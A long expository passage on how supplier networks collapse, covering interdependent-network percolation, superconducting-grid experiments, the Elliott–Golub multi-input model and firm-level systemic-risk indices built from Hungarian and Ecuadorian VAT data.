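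This kind of collapse is harder to detect than the one in random networks. The damaged area is tiny at first, so the giant component does not shrink faster as the collapse approaches. Each failure also caused fewer than one new failure on average, which would normally suggest the cascade was dying out. A national average can therefore look reassuring while one area is close to failing.

A local shock can also create the hole directly. *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks* (Berezin, Bashan and colleagues, 2013) models the removal of all nodes within a circle from one of two coupled lattices. The hole spread through the whole system only if the circle exceeded a critical radius. That radius did not depend on the size of the network, so the share of nodes destroyed at the start could be close to zero in a very large network, whereas random losses must remove a substantial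 fraction to cause collapse. The hole spreads because the partners of the lost nodes are all nearby, which concentrates the secondary damage around its edge.

Berezin and colleagues compare such a network to water that stays liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. The network looks intact, but a large enough hole would make it collapse. For suppliers, "near" could mean in the same industry as well as in the same town, so losing many firms that serve the same customers may be worse than losing as many firms spread across the economy. This is only an analogy until data show that real firms' dependencies cluster in this way. Firms, unlike the lattice's nodes, can also buy from outside the damaged area.

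### Laboratory tests

Physicists can't take apart a country's infrastructure to test these predictions, so they have built interdependent networks out of superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough.

In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) made two grids of indium oxide and placed one above the other, separated by a layer that blocked electric current but let heat through. If a segment of one grid stops superconducting, it heats up and warms the segment above or below it, which may then stop superconducting too. The current also reroutes, which can overload other segments. Heat is therefore the dependency between the two grids, and the current paths are the links within each grid.

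Each grid's resistance changed gradually as the researchers warmed it on its own. When they sent a large enough current through both grids at once, the two suddenly lost superconductivity together. To restore it, the researchers had to cool the coupled grids below the temperature at which they had lost it, because the hot segments kept one another hot. If supplier networks behaved similarly, reducing losses to their level just before a collapse would not reverse it.

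In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025) produced the same jump without a second network, by using a larger current in a single grid so that heat passed between its segments. They changed the material underneath to test whether heat was responsible. On glass, which retains more heat in the grid, the jump appeared at 100 microamperes. On silicon, the change was still gradual at that current and became abrupt at 170 microamperes. Near the critical current, the resistance stayed almost constant for tens or hundreds of seconds before it jumped, as the theory of the plateau predicts. The result matters for firms because they form a single network that can have two kinds of relationship in it.

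*The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the theory applies. It uses a model calibrated on the experiments to vary how far heat spreads. The model reproduced gradual decline, spreading holes and system-wide collapse. But heat that travels farther becomes weaker at each point, and in two coupled layers this could make superconductivity more stable during warming. In the abstract lattice models, by contrast, a distant partner is as indispensable as a near one. A buyer's position may be closer to the heat model when orders are divided among many distant suppliers, because each one matters less.

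The experiments show that dependence can turn a gradual change into a sudden one in a real physical system, and that a long plateau can come before the sudden change. They provide no evidence about how many suppliers a country can lose, because companies, unlike segments of indium oxide, can hold stock or buy from a competing supplier.

### When coupling protects a power grid

The strongest challenge to the theory concerns power grids, the example that motivated it. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) argue in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that grids do not fail as the percolation models assume. Because current reroutes after each failure, the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away.

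They simulated the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and gave it a communication network with almost the same layout. They then removed 5 percent of the nodes at random and tested how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. As they increased the number of grid nodes with a communication partner, the results depended on what the partner did:

- If the communication nodes had reliable batteries, more coupling made the grid safer. Operators could see overloaded lines and reduce demand or generation before the lines failed.
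- If communication nodes could fail in a local power cut, more coupling still made the grid safer.
- If a grid node stopped as soon as its communication node failed, more coupling made the grid less safe.

Korkali and colleagues also ran the model of Buldyrev and colleagues on the same network, and in that model any coupling did harm. They consider their own third version unrealistic for a well-designed grid. Valdez and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of results to whether the loss of a control unit stops the power station. If it does, the physical model's results agree with those of percolation. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a moderate number of connections also lowered the risk of a large cascade.

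The objection shows that the number of connections between two systems is a poor measure of danger. A link that carries a warning or an alternative supply can stop a cascade, while one that a node cannot work without can spread it. An online ordering system, for instance, makes a firm safer if staff can fall back on paper, but more fragile if they can't. The objection does not show that percolation models are always too pessimistic. Without any communication network, the simulated Polish grid was considerably more vulnerable to random losses than a simple model of spreading failure suggested.

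### Connected firms and supplied firms

The giant component is a reasonable first measure of how much of an electricity or telephone network still works, because a telephone that can reach only three others is of little use. But Artime and colleagues found no general agreement on how to measure a network's health, and researchers have set the threshold for failure anywhere from 1 to 80 percent of the network's original size.

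For suppliers, the measure can be wrong in both directions. If the six firms in the fire-engine chain had no links to the rest of the economy, they would all count as failed under percolation, even though they could still build fire engines. If the coating shop closed in a well-connected economy, the other five would count as working because of their links to one another and to other firms, but the spring maker would have no wire and the assembler would soon have no pumps.

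The error can be large in the reference network. If half of its firms stopped at random, about 99 percent of the others would still belong to the giant component, because each started with about eight links. But there would be a one in four chance that both suppliers of a given input had stopped. Since each firm needs two inputs, about 44 percent of the remaining firms would have to stop at the first step.

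Another problem with the coupled model is that it pairs nodes one to one, with each partner depending on the other. A pump builder cannot work without valves, but the valve maker does not need pumps. Gao and colleagues removed the requirement that dependence be mutual, so that one node can depend on a second, which depends on a third. Two fully coupled random networks then collapse after losing a single node, however many links they have. An economy is far less fragile than this, since firms close every day without causing a collapse. Other firms survive these losses because many of their inputs come from more than one supplier or can arrive late.

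The threshold of 38.6 percent is therefore not an estimate for any supplier network. The coupled model fits best where firms depend on a system that must be connected to work, such as telecommunications or electricity, and that system depends on the firms for parts and repairs. The sudden collapse comes from the square in the equation, because a node has to meet two conditions at once and its failure makes both harder for other nodes to meet. A firm with two essential inputs faces the same kind of double condition, even without a second network.

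## Why products with several essential inputs fail abruptly

The valve maker in the fire-engine chain needs both housings and springs, so a second supplier of housings doesn't help when no springs arrive. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) shows that a network of firms that each need several inputs can collapse suddenly, even if every firm has a backup supplier for every input.

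### From one tier to the next

In the model, every firm needs m essential inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. The link to each supplier works with probability x, independently of the others. A link might fail because a shipment is lost or the supplier misunderstands the order. A firm produces if, for each input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that is itself producing.

The firms are arranged in tiers. Firms in tier 0 need only standard goods and always produce, tier 1 buys from tier 0, and so on downstream. If a share r of the firms in one tier produce, the share in the next tier follows in four steps:

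1. A given supplier delivers with probability xr, because it has to be producing and the link has to work.
2. All n suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − xr)^n.
3. The firm therefore gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)^n.
4. It needs all m inputs, so it produces with probability

R(r) = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, as in the reference network, and 10 percent of links fail. In tier 1, a given input is missing with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so 0.99² = 98.0 percent of firms produce. In tier 2, a given supplier delivers with probability 0.9 × 0.980 = 0.882, so 97.2 percent of firms produce. The losses soon level off, but if 20 percent of links fail, they keep growing from tier to tier.

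| Links failing | Producing in tier 1 | Tier 3 | Tier 6 | Tier 10 | Very deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 15% | 96% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| 20% | 92% | 82% | 69% | 42% | 0% |
| 25% | 88% | 69% | 34% | Under 1% | 0% |

### Where the collapse comes

Far downstream, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so the share producing must satisfy r = R(r). With two inputs and two suppliers for each, write s for xr, the chance that a given supplier delivers. Then r = s²(2 − s)². Since r is also s/x, dividing both sides by s gives

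1/x = s(2 − s)².

The right-hand side has a maximum of 32/27, at s = 2/3. If 1/x exceeds this, the equation has no solution and no share above zero can sustain itself. The network therefore collapses when x falls below 27/32, or once about 15.6 percent of links have failed. Just before that, 64/81 of the firms, or 79 percent, are still producing.

A cyber attack usually stops a whole firm rather than a single supply link. *Networks and Economic Fragility* (Elliott and Golub, 2022) gives the equation for that case, R(r) = x(1 − (1 − r)^n)^m, where x is now the share of firms that escape the shock. The threshold is again 15.6 percent, because the valve maker lacks springs whether the spring maker has stopped or its deliveries can't get through. But only two thirds of all firms are working just before the collapse, because the attacked firms now also count as lost.

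The firms in the reference network buy from one another at random, so there is no first tier that always produces. Failures can keep circulating, and the network behaves like one with very many tiers. When 500 of its 10,000 firms are down, about 59 others stop. With 1,000 down, 303 others stop, and with 1,500 down, 1,162 do. At about 1,563, the remaining two thirds of the network stop too. If each outage lasts five weeks, keeping 1,563 firms down would take just over 310 new compromises a week.

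Elliott and colleagues also derive a formula that gives the threshold for any number of inputs and suppliers. If z is 1 divided by the chance that a given input is missing, the network is at its threshold when

z − 1 = mn(z^(1/n) − 1).

With two suppliers per input and m essential inputs, the network collapses once the chance that a given supplier fails to deliver exceeds 1/(2m − 1). For three inputs, that threshold is one in five. At the threshold, each input is missing one time in 25, so 0.96³ = 88.5 percent of firms produce. A supplier delivers only if it produces and its link works, so links must work with probability 0.8/0.885 = 0.904. The network can therefore lose 9.6 percent of its links before it collapses.

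| Essential inputs per firm | Loss at the threshold with two suppliers per input | Three suppliers | Four suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (gradual decline) | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 35.3% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 26.9% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 19.7% | 32.2% |

When firms need two inputs, adding a third supplier for each input more than doubles the loss that the network can survive. Firms with three inputs and three suppliers for each also do better than firms with two inputs and two suppliers for each, so the extra supplier more than offsets the extra input. But products that need more inputs fail with less warning. With two suppliers per input, 94 percent of firms that need five inputs are still producing just before the links become too weak to sustain production, compared with 79 percent of firms that need two.

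### Why a single essential input is different

If each firm needs only one input and has two suppliers for it, the share of firms still producing is (2x − 1)/x², where x is the probability that a supply link works. This share falls smoothly to zero as link failures approach 50 percent, much as the giant component of a single random network does.

Networks whose products need two inputs fail abruptly because a small group of surviving firms can't sustain itself. Suppose only 5 percent of suppliers are producing, every link works, and each input has two possible suppliers. A customer that needs one input has a 9.75 percent chance of finding a producing supplier, so the share of firms producing grows with each tier. A customer that needs two inputs must find a producing supplier for both. Its chance is 0.0975², or about 1 percent, and in the following tier the share falls below 0.1 percent.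 A one-input network can therefore settle at any size, whereas a two-input network that can no longer sustain a large share of its firms collapses to zero.

### Why firms may leave the network at the edge

Firms might not avoid the threshold even if they knew about it. In the second part of their model, Elliott and colleagues let each firm pay to make its own links more reliable, for example by checking a supplier's work or finding another supplier. They then compare the firms' choices with the choice of a planner who sets the same reliability for every firm and weighs total output against total cost.

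Suppose each firm in a network needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, and the network is exactly at its threshold, with 79.0 percent of firms producing. If one firm makes its own links one percentage point more reliable, its chance of producing rises to 79.9 percent. If every firm does the same, the chance rises to 88.1 percent. A single firm can obtain only the first improvement because it is too small to affect the network. A planner who sets reliability for every firm can obtain the second, and each increase in reliability is worth more the closer the network is to the threshold. The planner would therefore never stop near the threshold. If getting safely past it were too expensive, the planner would spend almost nothing on protection.

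What firms do on their own depends on how profitable production is compared with the cost of protection:

- If it is barely profitable, firms don't invest and the network produces almost nothing.
- If it is very profitable, they invest enough to keep the network away from the edge.
- Over a whole range in between, their choices leave it at the edge.

Within that middle range, higher profitability leads more firms to produce but hardly makes their links more reliable. The added competition cuts each firm's profit, and suppliers are dependable enough that further precautions seem unnecessary. Elliott and colleagues proved this for products with three or more essential inputs. For products with two, they have only numerical results, which show the same pattern.

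Each firm ignores how its reliability benefits its customers, their customers and consumers. The coating shop, for instance, would undervalue any precaution against an outage, because most of the lost work would be at other firms. Firms do have some extra incentive to stay running, because they can win sales from rivals that have stopped. But in the model, this incentive never outweighs the benefits they ignore while the network is producing, so firms always protect themselves too little.

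Even if firms know a shock is possible, the problem remains when the shock is unlikely enough, because each firm still prefers that the others pay to guard against it. A small subsidy raises output in normal times but can leave the network close to collapse. Making it less fragile takes a large and permanent change in costs or profits. These results are theoretical, and Elliott and colleagues did not measure how many real industries are in the middle range. They would expect industries with low profit margins and few possible suppliers per firm to be there.

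### Products that depend on a fragile one

Real products differ in how many inputs they need and how many firms make each one. When Elliott and colleagues included these differences in their model, production still collapsed abruptly. They also found a weakest-link rule. If a product is on the edge of collapse, every product that needs it, directly or indirectly, is too. If springs are on the edge, so are valves, pumps and fire engines, and the fire engine assembler can't remove the risk by finding more pump builders.

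In one numerical example with seven products, four needed only one another, while the other three also needed one of those four. A slight weakening of all links wiped out the three dependent products but barely affected the four. The four could not have failed while the other three survived, because the three can't be made without their input. When products all need one another, directly or indirectly, a slight weakening wipes out either all of them or none.

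Fragility can also spread between industries that buy from each other on the open market. Elliott and colleagues simulated 100 industries in which lower total output made every firm's business less profitable, so the surviving firms invested less in reliability. When 12 industries on the brink of failure collapsed, only one more followed. When 24 failed at the start, the total reached 50, and when 26 failed, all 100 eventually did. The three simulated economies also differed in how profitable their other industries were, so the two extra initial failures don't fully explain the jump from 50 to 100.

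### A collapse takes time to finish

The same recursion can describe successive weeks instead of tiers if each firm can work for one more week after its suppliers stop. Suppose an attacker stops 2,000 firms in the reference network, more than the threshold, and keeps them down. The number of working firms falls from 8,000 to 7,373 after one week, 6,934 after two and 5,882 after five. Elliott and colleagues note that the first few steps can look like a few firms in difficulty. The decline then speeds up, and after fourteen weeks only about 115 firms are still working.

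If a single wave of attacks disables 2,000 firms and all of them return after five weeks, the network recovers, even though the wave is well above the threshold. The network can rebuild itself once every attacked firm is repaired if more than 38 percent of firms are still working at that point, which in this example is true for nine weeks. By the tenth week, only 33 percent are working, and the decline continues even if every attacked firm is repaired, because too many firms are waiting for parts from others that are also waiting. A government could still restart production with imported parts, which the calculation leaves out.

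### Assumptions that make the model too gloomy

Production collapses suddenly only when supply chains are very deep or firms supply one another in loops. In a network that stops at tier 6, about the depth of the average US defence supply chain, production falls steeply but not abruptly as more links fail. If each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, about a third of the firms in the last tier still produce when 25 percent of links fail.

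The more essential inputs a product needs, the more steeply production falls as supply links fail. In an example by Elliott and colleagues with six tiers, five inputs and four suppliers for each input, production fell from 80 to 10 percent when the share of working links dropped from 66 to 61 percent. Some supply chains are longer. Elliott and Golub report that Toyota mapped its suppliers ten levels deep after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and found 400,000 items. A sudden collapse is therefore a fair approximation for complicated products, but not for simple products with short chains.

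A harsher assumption is that a firm either produces at its normal rate or stops. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) treats a similar all-or-nothing rule as an extreme case, useful for studying cascades when firms can't substitute one input for another. Under that rule, an input is essential if it makes up at least 5 percent of a buyer's spending, which would exclude a cheap spring that a valve can't work without.

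In Elliott and Jackson's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), firms can produce less without stopping altogether. The paper estimates that a 5 percent shortage of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, would at first prevent the production of 5 percent of the roughly $5 trillion of goods that use them, a loss of $250 billion. Rising prices would then direct the scarce circuits to their most valuable uses, and once prices and production had fully adjusted, the loss would be about $25 billion. Even the early loss is proportional to the shortage, with no threshold at which all production stops. For goods that suppliers can divide among customers, such as steel or fuel, this model is more believable than one with abrupt failure.

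The assumption that firms can't find new suppliers matters just as much. If each buyer could choose two working suppliers of each input from an open market, 92 percent of firms would still produce when 20 percent of orders failed, and there would be no abrupt collapse. Elliott and Golub cite evidence that firms often can't replace a specialised supplier within a quarter, which is longer than a five-week outage. The model is therefore reasonable for a coating made to one customer's specification, but it overstates the risk of failure for ordinary screws.

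Large enough stocks can prevent a collapse as well as delay one. In *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) simulated firms whose productivity varies at random and which store perishable inputs. For a given size of variation, the economy was stable if stocks were above a critical level, but below that level a large economy almost certainly collapsed eventually. If productivity varied too much, even very large stocks did not help. Output became much more erratic as stocks fell towards the critical level, which would give defenders a warning. Having enough alternative suppliers eliminated the risk of collapse, provided that firms could switch before the crisis was over.

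However, stocks cost money, and Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to cut them until the economy is close to the critical level. Their model does not include those costs, so they have not simulated this effect. Their argument still resembles the finding about investment in links, and it means defenders can't assume firms will hold enough stock just because stock would protect the network.

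### Assumptions that make it too hopeful

In the model, either of an input's two suppliers can fill a firm's whole order, no matter how many other customers have also lost a supplier. If each could supply only half, and the firm needed the full amount to run at all, losing either one would stop the firm, so having two would give no protection. Even with some spare capacity, the second supplier is most likely to run short when many firms fail at once, which is when the backup is needed.

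Failures in the model are also random and independent, so a firm's two suppliers rarely fail together unless failures are widespread across the network. Two suppliers that use the same software or buy from the same upstream firm fail together more often, and an attacker can choose to stop both.

Finally, every firm in the model is so small that losing any one of them makes no difference to the total. This is why the threshold is a percentage of firms or links. If hundreds of customers depend on one firm for a part that nobody else makes, losing that firm could do more damage than losing hundreds of others at random.

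## Firms that cannot be replaced, singly or together

Researchers can use tax records to look for firms that many others depend on and can't replace. In the two countries they have studied most closely, a few dozen firms are extremely important and nearly all the rest are unimportant on their own. In one of these countries, some pairs of unimportant firms could also do enormous damage if both stopped operating at once.

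### Supplier networks from tax records

Most countries charge value added tax (VAT) on sales between firms. Where firms report this tax separately for each customer, officials can work out who buys from whom and for how much. If the spring maker paid the coating shop £20,000 in VAT at a rate of 20 percent, it bought £100,000 worth of coated wire.

In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) used such records to map Hungary's 2017 supplier network of 91,595 firms. An earlier version with the same title (2021) explains how they prepared the data. Hungarian firms reported trade with a partner only if the tax on it exceeded about €3,000 in the year. To remove one-off purchases, the researchers kept only links with at least two transactions, the first and last at least 90 days apart. That left 54 percent of the links but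 93 percent of the trade by value.

The records show what each delivery cost but not what was in it. The researchers therefore assume that each firm makes a single product, which they infer from its industry code, one of 615 in the European system that Hungary uses. A shop that coats wire against rust and one that colours garden furniture could share a code, and the model would then treat them as substitutes.

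Few countries have data this detailed. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) lists Belgium, Ecuador, Hungary and Spain as having VAT data on links between firms, and Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands as having data on payments through major banks. Researchers can use these datasets only under strict confidentiality agreements. The United States has no VAT, so the Pentagon could not map its lower-tier suppliers from VAT records.

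### How the index is calculated

A firm's Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) is the share of total output lost when that firm fails. To calculate it, a computer simulates the firm's shutdown, works out how much production its customers and suppliers lose, then does the same for their customers and suppliers, and continues until the changes become negligible.

A customer's loss depends on the kind of input it is missing. Output falls in proportion to the scarcest essential input, so a valve maker that receives half its springs and half its housings makes half as many valves. Losing a non-essential input reduces output only by that input's share of the firm's spending. If floor mats make up 4 percent of what the fire-engine assembler buys, losing them all reduces its output by 4 percent. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) describes a third class of inputs, such as consulting, whose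 loss has no effect in the short run.

In the Hungarian study, the products that farms, factories, power companies and builders buy from one another are essential inputs, while the services they buy are non-essential. For shops and service firms, every input is non-essential.

Losses also travel upstream. If a firm that buys a third of a supplier's output stops, the supplier loses a third of its sales.

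The model does not search for new suppliers. Instead, it reduces the damage to customers by a replaceability factor:

replaceability factor = the failed firm's normal sales ÷ what its industry can still produce, up to a maximum of 1.

A low factor means that the firm is easy to replace. In an example by Diem and colleagues, a supplier with a factor of 10 percent provides half of an input that a customer uses. When the supplier's production falls by 20 percent, the customer loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 percent of its output. Without any replacement, it would lose 10 percent.

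If a firm with 20 percent of the market stops completely, its factor is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. If the firm has half of the market or more, the factor is 1, because its rivals would have to at least double their production to fill the gap.

In the fire-engine chain, for example, suppose the coating shop has a fifth of the national market for coated wire and is the spring maker's only supplier. Suppose also that every firm further downstream is the only one of its kind in the country, and that all their inputs in the chain are essential. When the shop stops, the spring maker loses 25 percent of its output, and so does every firm after it.

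| Firm | Annual sales | Output lost | Sales lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coating shop | £1m | 100% | £1m |
| Other coating shops | £4m | 0% | £0 |
| Spring maker | £2m | 25% | £0.5m |
| Moulding firm | £3m | 0% | £0 |
| Valve maker | £6m | 25% | £1.5m |
| Pump builder | £9m | 25% | £2.25m |
| Assembler | £15m | 25% | £3.75m |
| Total | £40m | 22.5% | £9m |

The shop's index is 22.5 percent, nine times its share of total sales. If nobody could replace any of its work, the loss would be £33 million and the index 82.5 percent.

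The moulding firm loses nothing in this calculation, although the valve maker now needs a quarter fewer housings. The model tracks shortages and lost orders separately, then takes the larger of the two losses for each firm, so a shortage at the valve maker never becomes a lost order for the moulding firm.

### The critical firms in Hungary

Diem and colleagues calculated the index for each of the 91,595 Hungarian firms. The mean was about 0.018 percent of national output, and the median was 0.00017 percent. The mean was about 100 times the median because a few firms had extremely high values. Only 165 firms had an index above 1 percent.

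The 32 top-ranked firms all had an index of about 23 percent, and the index dropped steeply for the firms ranked just below them. Together, the 32 accounted for 45 percent of the sum of all firms' indices.

These firms share one index value because about two thirds of them supply each other, directly or indirectly, with inputs that are essential and hard to replace. If one stops, the others stop too, so it makes no difference which one fails first. The remaining third are small firms that supply this group without belonging to it. Their index is high only because of the firms they supply, as with the coating shop in the fire-engine chain.

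A list of the largest companies would miss these firms, which supports part of the fear about small suppliers. Size predicts the index reasonably well for most firms, but the largest firms on the plateau were about 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and firms of similar size elsewhere in the network could have very different indices.

The list also changes quickly. Twelve of the 32 firms on the plateau in 2016 had left it by 2017, and 12 others had joined. Diem and colleagues suggest that some firms may have found additional suppliers, ended a supply relationship or lost market share. A protection programme based on a list several years old would therefore cover some firms that no longer matter much and miss others that have become important.

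The results depend heavily on the assumptions about inputs and replacement:

| Assumption | Firms on the plateau | Index of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 32 | 23% |
| No replacement of suppliers | 743 | 30% |
| Every input essential, with replacement | 66 | 42% |
| Every input non-essential | No plateau | – |

About 700 firms therefore stay off the plateau only because other firms can replace them. A small supplier stays unimportant only while its competitors can take over its orders, and a campaign against many firms could prevent that.

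Governments could recalculate the index often enough to follow such changes. Devetak and Klimek cut the calculation time for an artificial economy of 100,000 firms from 16 hours to 7 minutes. Their program can also weight losses by something other than output, such as jobs. A health ministry could in principle count only losses at firms that deliver medical supplies, which would bring the index closer to measuring a capability.

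### Why industry totals mislead

Most countries have only tables that show how much one whole industry buys from another, and these can hide the firms that matter. Suppose a country has two spring makers of equal size, one selling only to valve makers and the other only to mattress makers. The industry table shows that half of all springs go to each use. If the first spring maker stops, the valve makers lose all their springs and the mattress makers lose none, but a model based on the table predicts that both industries will lose half.

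In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2024) compared two models of the same shocks in a larger Hungarian network of 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 links. One model represented individual firms and the other whole industries. The shocks resembled the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also built 1,000 artificial versions of the shocks that were identical at the industry level but hit different firms. The industry model underestimated the loss of output by up to 37 percent.

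The error arises because firms in the same industry have different trading partners. On average, the mix of industries that two such firms bought from overlapped by only 19.3 percent, and the mix they sold to overlapped by only 23.5 percent.

The error could be larger for a cyber campaign than for a pandemic, because a pandemic affects most firms in an industry to some degree, while an attack can stop one firm completely and leave another untouched. A ministry that knows only that 95 percent of an industry is still working can't tell whether the missing 5 percent matters.

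### Pairs that do more damage than their sum

As in the example of the four slaughterhouses, protecting only the firms with the highest scores would leave a gap, because firms with low scores may do far more damage together than separately. The amplification factor measures this:

amplification factor = damage when the firms fail together ÷ sum of the damages when each fails alone.

If losing either of two firms would reduce a country's output by 1 percent, but losing both would reduce it by 6 percent, the factor is 3, because the joint loss is three times the sum of the separate losses. The factor can also be below 1, for example when two suppliers provide different essential inputs to the same factory, since losing either one already stops the factory.

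In the reference network, amplification is rare and mild. A single failure stops no other firm, and two failures stop a third firm only if they remove both of its suppliers of the same input. About 20,000 of the 50 million possible pairs of firms, or 0.04 percent, meet this condition. The amplification factor is then usually 1.5, because three firms stop instead of two.

Real networks can reach far higher factors because the third firm may be one that much of the economy depends on. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) studied Ecuador's 2015 network of 86,385 firms and almost 3.4 million links. The network has a plateau of 64 firms, and in the model the failure of any one of them could stop more than 80 percent of the network's output. To test whether less important firms could do similar damage together,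 they excluded the 95 firms with an index above 10 percent.

They first examined two million random pairs of firms. Most did about as much damage together as separately, and only 0.14 percent had a factor above four, meaning they did more than four times as much damage together. Nearly all of those were harmless, because the factor can be large even when the damage is tiny. If two firms could each reduce a country's output by a millionth alone and by a ten-thousandth together, the factor would be 50, but hardly anyone would notice the loss. Among the random pairs that could stop at least 1 percent of output, none had a factor above two.

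In a directed search, Fialkowski and colleagues found 30 pairs of low-risk firms whose joint failure would stop more than 80 percent of output. In the most extreme case, the two firms' separate indices added up to 0.36 percent, but together they stopped about 94 percent of output, 257 times as much. Such pairs are so rare that they raised the average damage from two simultaneous failures by only 0.71 percent.

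The researchers also found 40 such pairs in Ecuador's 2010 network, and three strongly amplified pairs appeared in both years. They then examined three smaller networks, each centred on one Ecuadorian industry. The one with a plateau contained five pairs of low-risk firms that could stop more than 80 percent of its output, while the two without a plateau contained none. This suggests that the most damaging pairs cause damage by bringing down firms that are critical on their own. If so, a stock or a reliable second supplier at those critical firms could make many dangerous pairs harmless at once, even if nobody had identified the pairs.

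### How joint failures defeat replacement

The replaceability factor explains why damage can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose ten equally large firms make springs, and each supplies one of ten equally large valve makers. When one spring maker stops, its factor is 10 ÷ 90, so its customer loses 11 percent of its output. When more spring makers stop, fewer are left to take over their orders, so the factor rises for every failed firm.

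| Spring makers stopped | Replaceability factor of each | Valve output lost | Amplification factor | Extra output needed from each survivor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 1.1% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 1.8 | 80% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 4.5 | 200% |
| 9 | 100% | 90% | 9 | None |

Replacement works well at first and then fails quickly. The damage grows further if one of the valve makers supplies a firm on the plateau, because a shortage that was too small to matter can then grow enough to stop much of the economy.

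The failed firms can be in different industries. If the second firm's failure cascades to the first firm's competitors, they can no longer take over its orders, even though nobody attacked them. Fialkowski and colleagues saw this kind of interaction between industries in 17 of the 32 most damaging pairs that they examined closely. An official who checked only whether each industry had enough independent suppliers would miss this risk.

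The last column of the table shows a weakness in the model. When five spring makers stop, the other five would each have to produce 80 percent more, and when eight stop, the remaining two would have to triple their output. Few factories could do that within weeks. If the five survivors could each add only 10 percent, the country would lose 45 percent of its valves instead of 10 percent. The formula treats five failed firms with a tenth of the market each as mostly replaceable, even though it treats a single failed firm with half the market as irreplaceable. It may underestimate the damage from attacks on many small firms in one industry.

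By contrast, DebtRank, a common measure of financial contagion, adds up the losses from separate failures. It estimates how losses spread among banks that have lent to each other. When one bank loses capital, the loans that other banks have made to it lose value, which reduces their capital too. If a bank would lose 30 percent of its capital from one borrower's failure and 30 percent from another's, it loses 60 percent when both fail. If each failure would cause a 70 percent loss, the bank loses 100 percent, because it can't lose more than it has. In DebtRank, each bank also passes on its losses only once.

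In DebtRank, the damage from a joint failure can never exceed the sum of the separate damages, because the model has no equivalent of a replacement supplier that a second failure could take away. Fialkowski and colleagues confirmed this for all pairs in a network of 19 banks. A regulator used to DebtRank might add up the scores of individual firms and treat the total as the worst case, but for supplier networks that total could be far too low.

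### Random losses and informed attacks

Dangerous pairs add little to the risk from a campaign that hits firms at random. Ecuador's low-risk firms form about 3.7 billion pairs, and Fialkowski and colleagues found 30 that could stop more than 80 percent of output. If attacks stopped 1,000 firms chosen at random, those firms would form about 500,000 pairs, with about a 0.4 percent chance that any of the 30 was among them.

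The same campaign would be much more likely to hit a firm that is critical on its own. If 64 of 86,385 firms are critical, 1,000 random attacks have about a 53 percent chance of stopping at least one of them. In Hungary, where 32 of 91,595 firms are critical, the chance is about 30 percent. Protecting a few dozen firms would therefore remove most of the risk that a random campaign causes a collapse through one or two critical failures.

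These figures probably understate the danger somewhat. The study also found ten groups of three low-risk firms, and one group of four, whose failure could stop more than 90 percent of output, and it probably missed many others. An economy has far more groups of three or four firms than pairs, so nobody knows how often a large random campaign would include a dangerous one.

An attacker who knew the network would need to disable only one critical firm or, if the government had protected all of those, a single pair of other firms, rather than carry out thousands of cheap break-ins. Knowledge of who supplies whom would be scarce, though, and even the firms themselves often lack it.

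The tax records are therefore worth protecting. Confidentiality agreements help, but Fessina and colleagues found that models could identify some of the most critical firms from less detailed data, so secrecy can't be the only defence. Membership of the Hungarian plateau also changes from year to year, so an attacker's information would go out of date. Reducing the number of critical firms would help against both kinds of attack. Researchers have begun to study how to do this by changing who supplies whom, as in *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2026).

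### Why the losses are mostly upper bounds

The index is unreliable as a forecast because it implies near-standstills of the whole economy implausibly often. Suppose a fire, a strike or a bankruptcy stopped each of Ecuador's 64 critical firms for a long period once every 50 years. If each stoppage halted more than 80 percent of the country's output, Ecuador would come close to a standstill more than once a year.

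It doesn't, at least partly because real firms can respond in ways that the model leaves out. The data are yearly totals and don't cover stocks or production times, so the steps of a cascade have no fixed length. Fialkowski and colleagues note that the largest cascades might take months to unfold. In that time, customers could use their stocks or find new suppliers. The data also exclude imports, which could replace some missing parts. Prices are missing too, although an important firm could outbid others for scarce supplies and keep running. Fialkowski and colleagues therefore regard their results as upper bounds if cascades are slow. Diem and colleagues recommend using the index to rank firms, not to predict losses.

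The numbers also vary with the year and the treatment of the data. Fessina and colleagues studied Ecuador in 2008 and removed supply links worth less than $22,300, which left 29,089 of 60,488 firms but 93 percent of the trade by value. They found a plateau of only 10 firms, each able to stop 40 to 50 percent of output. The 2015 figures therefore don't show that Ecuador became six times as fragile in seven years, or that it is much more fragile than Hungary.

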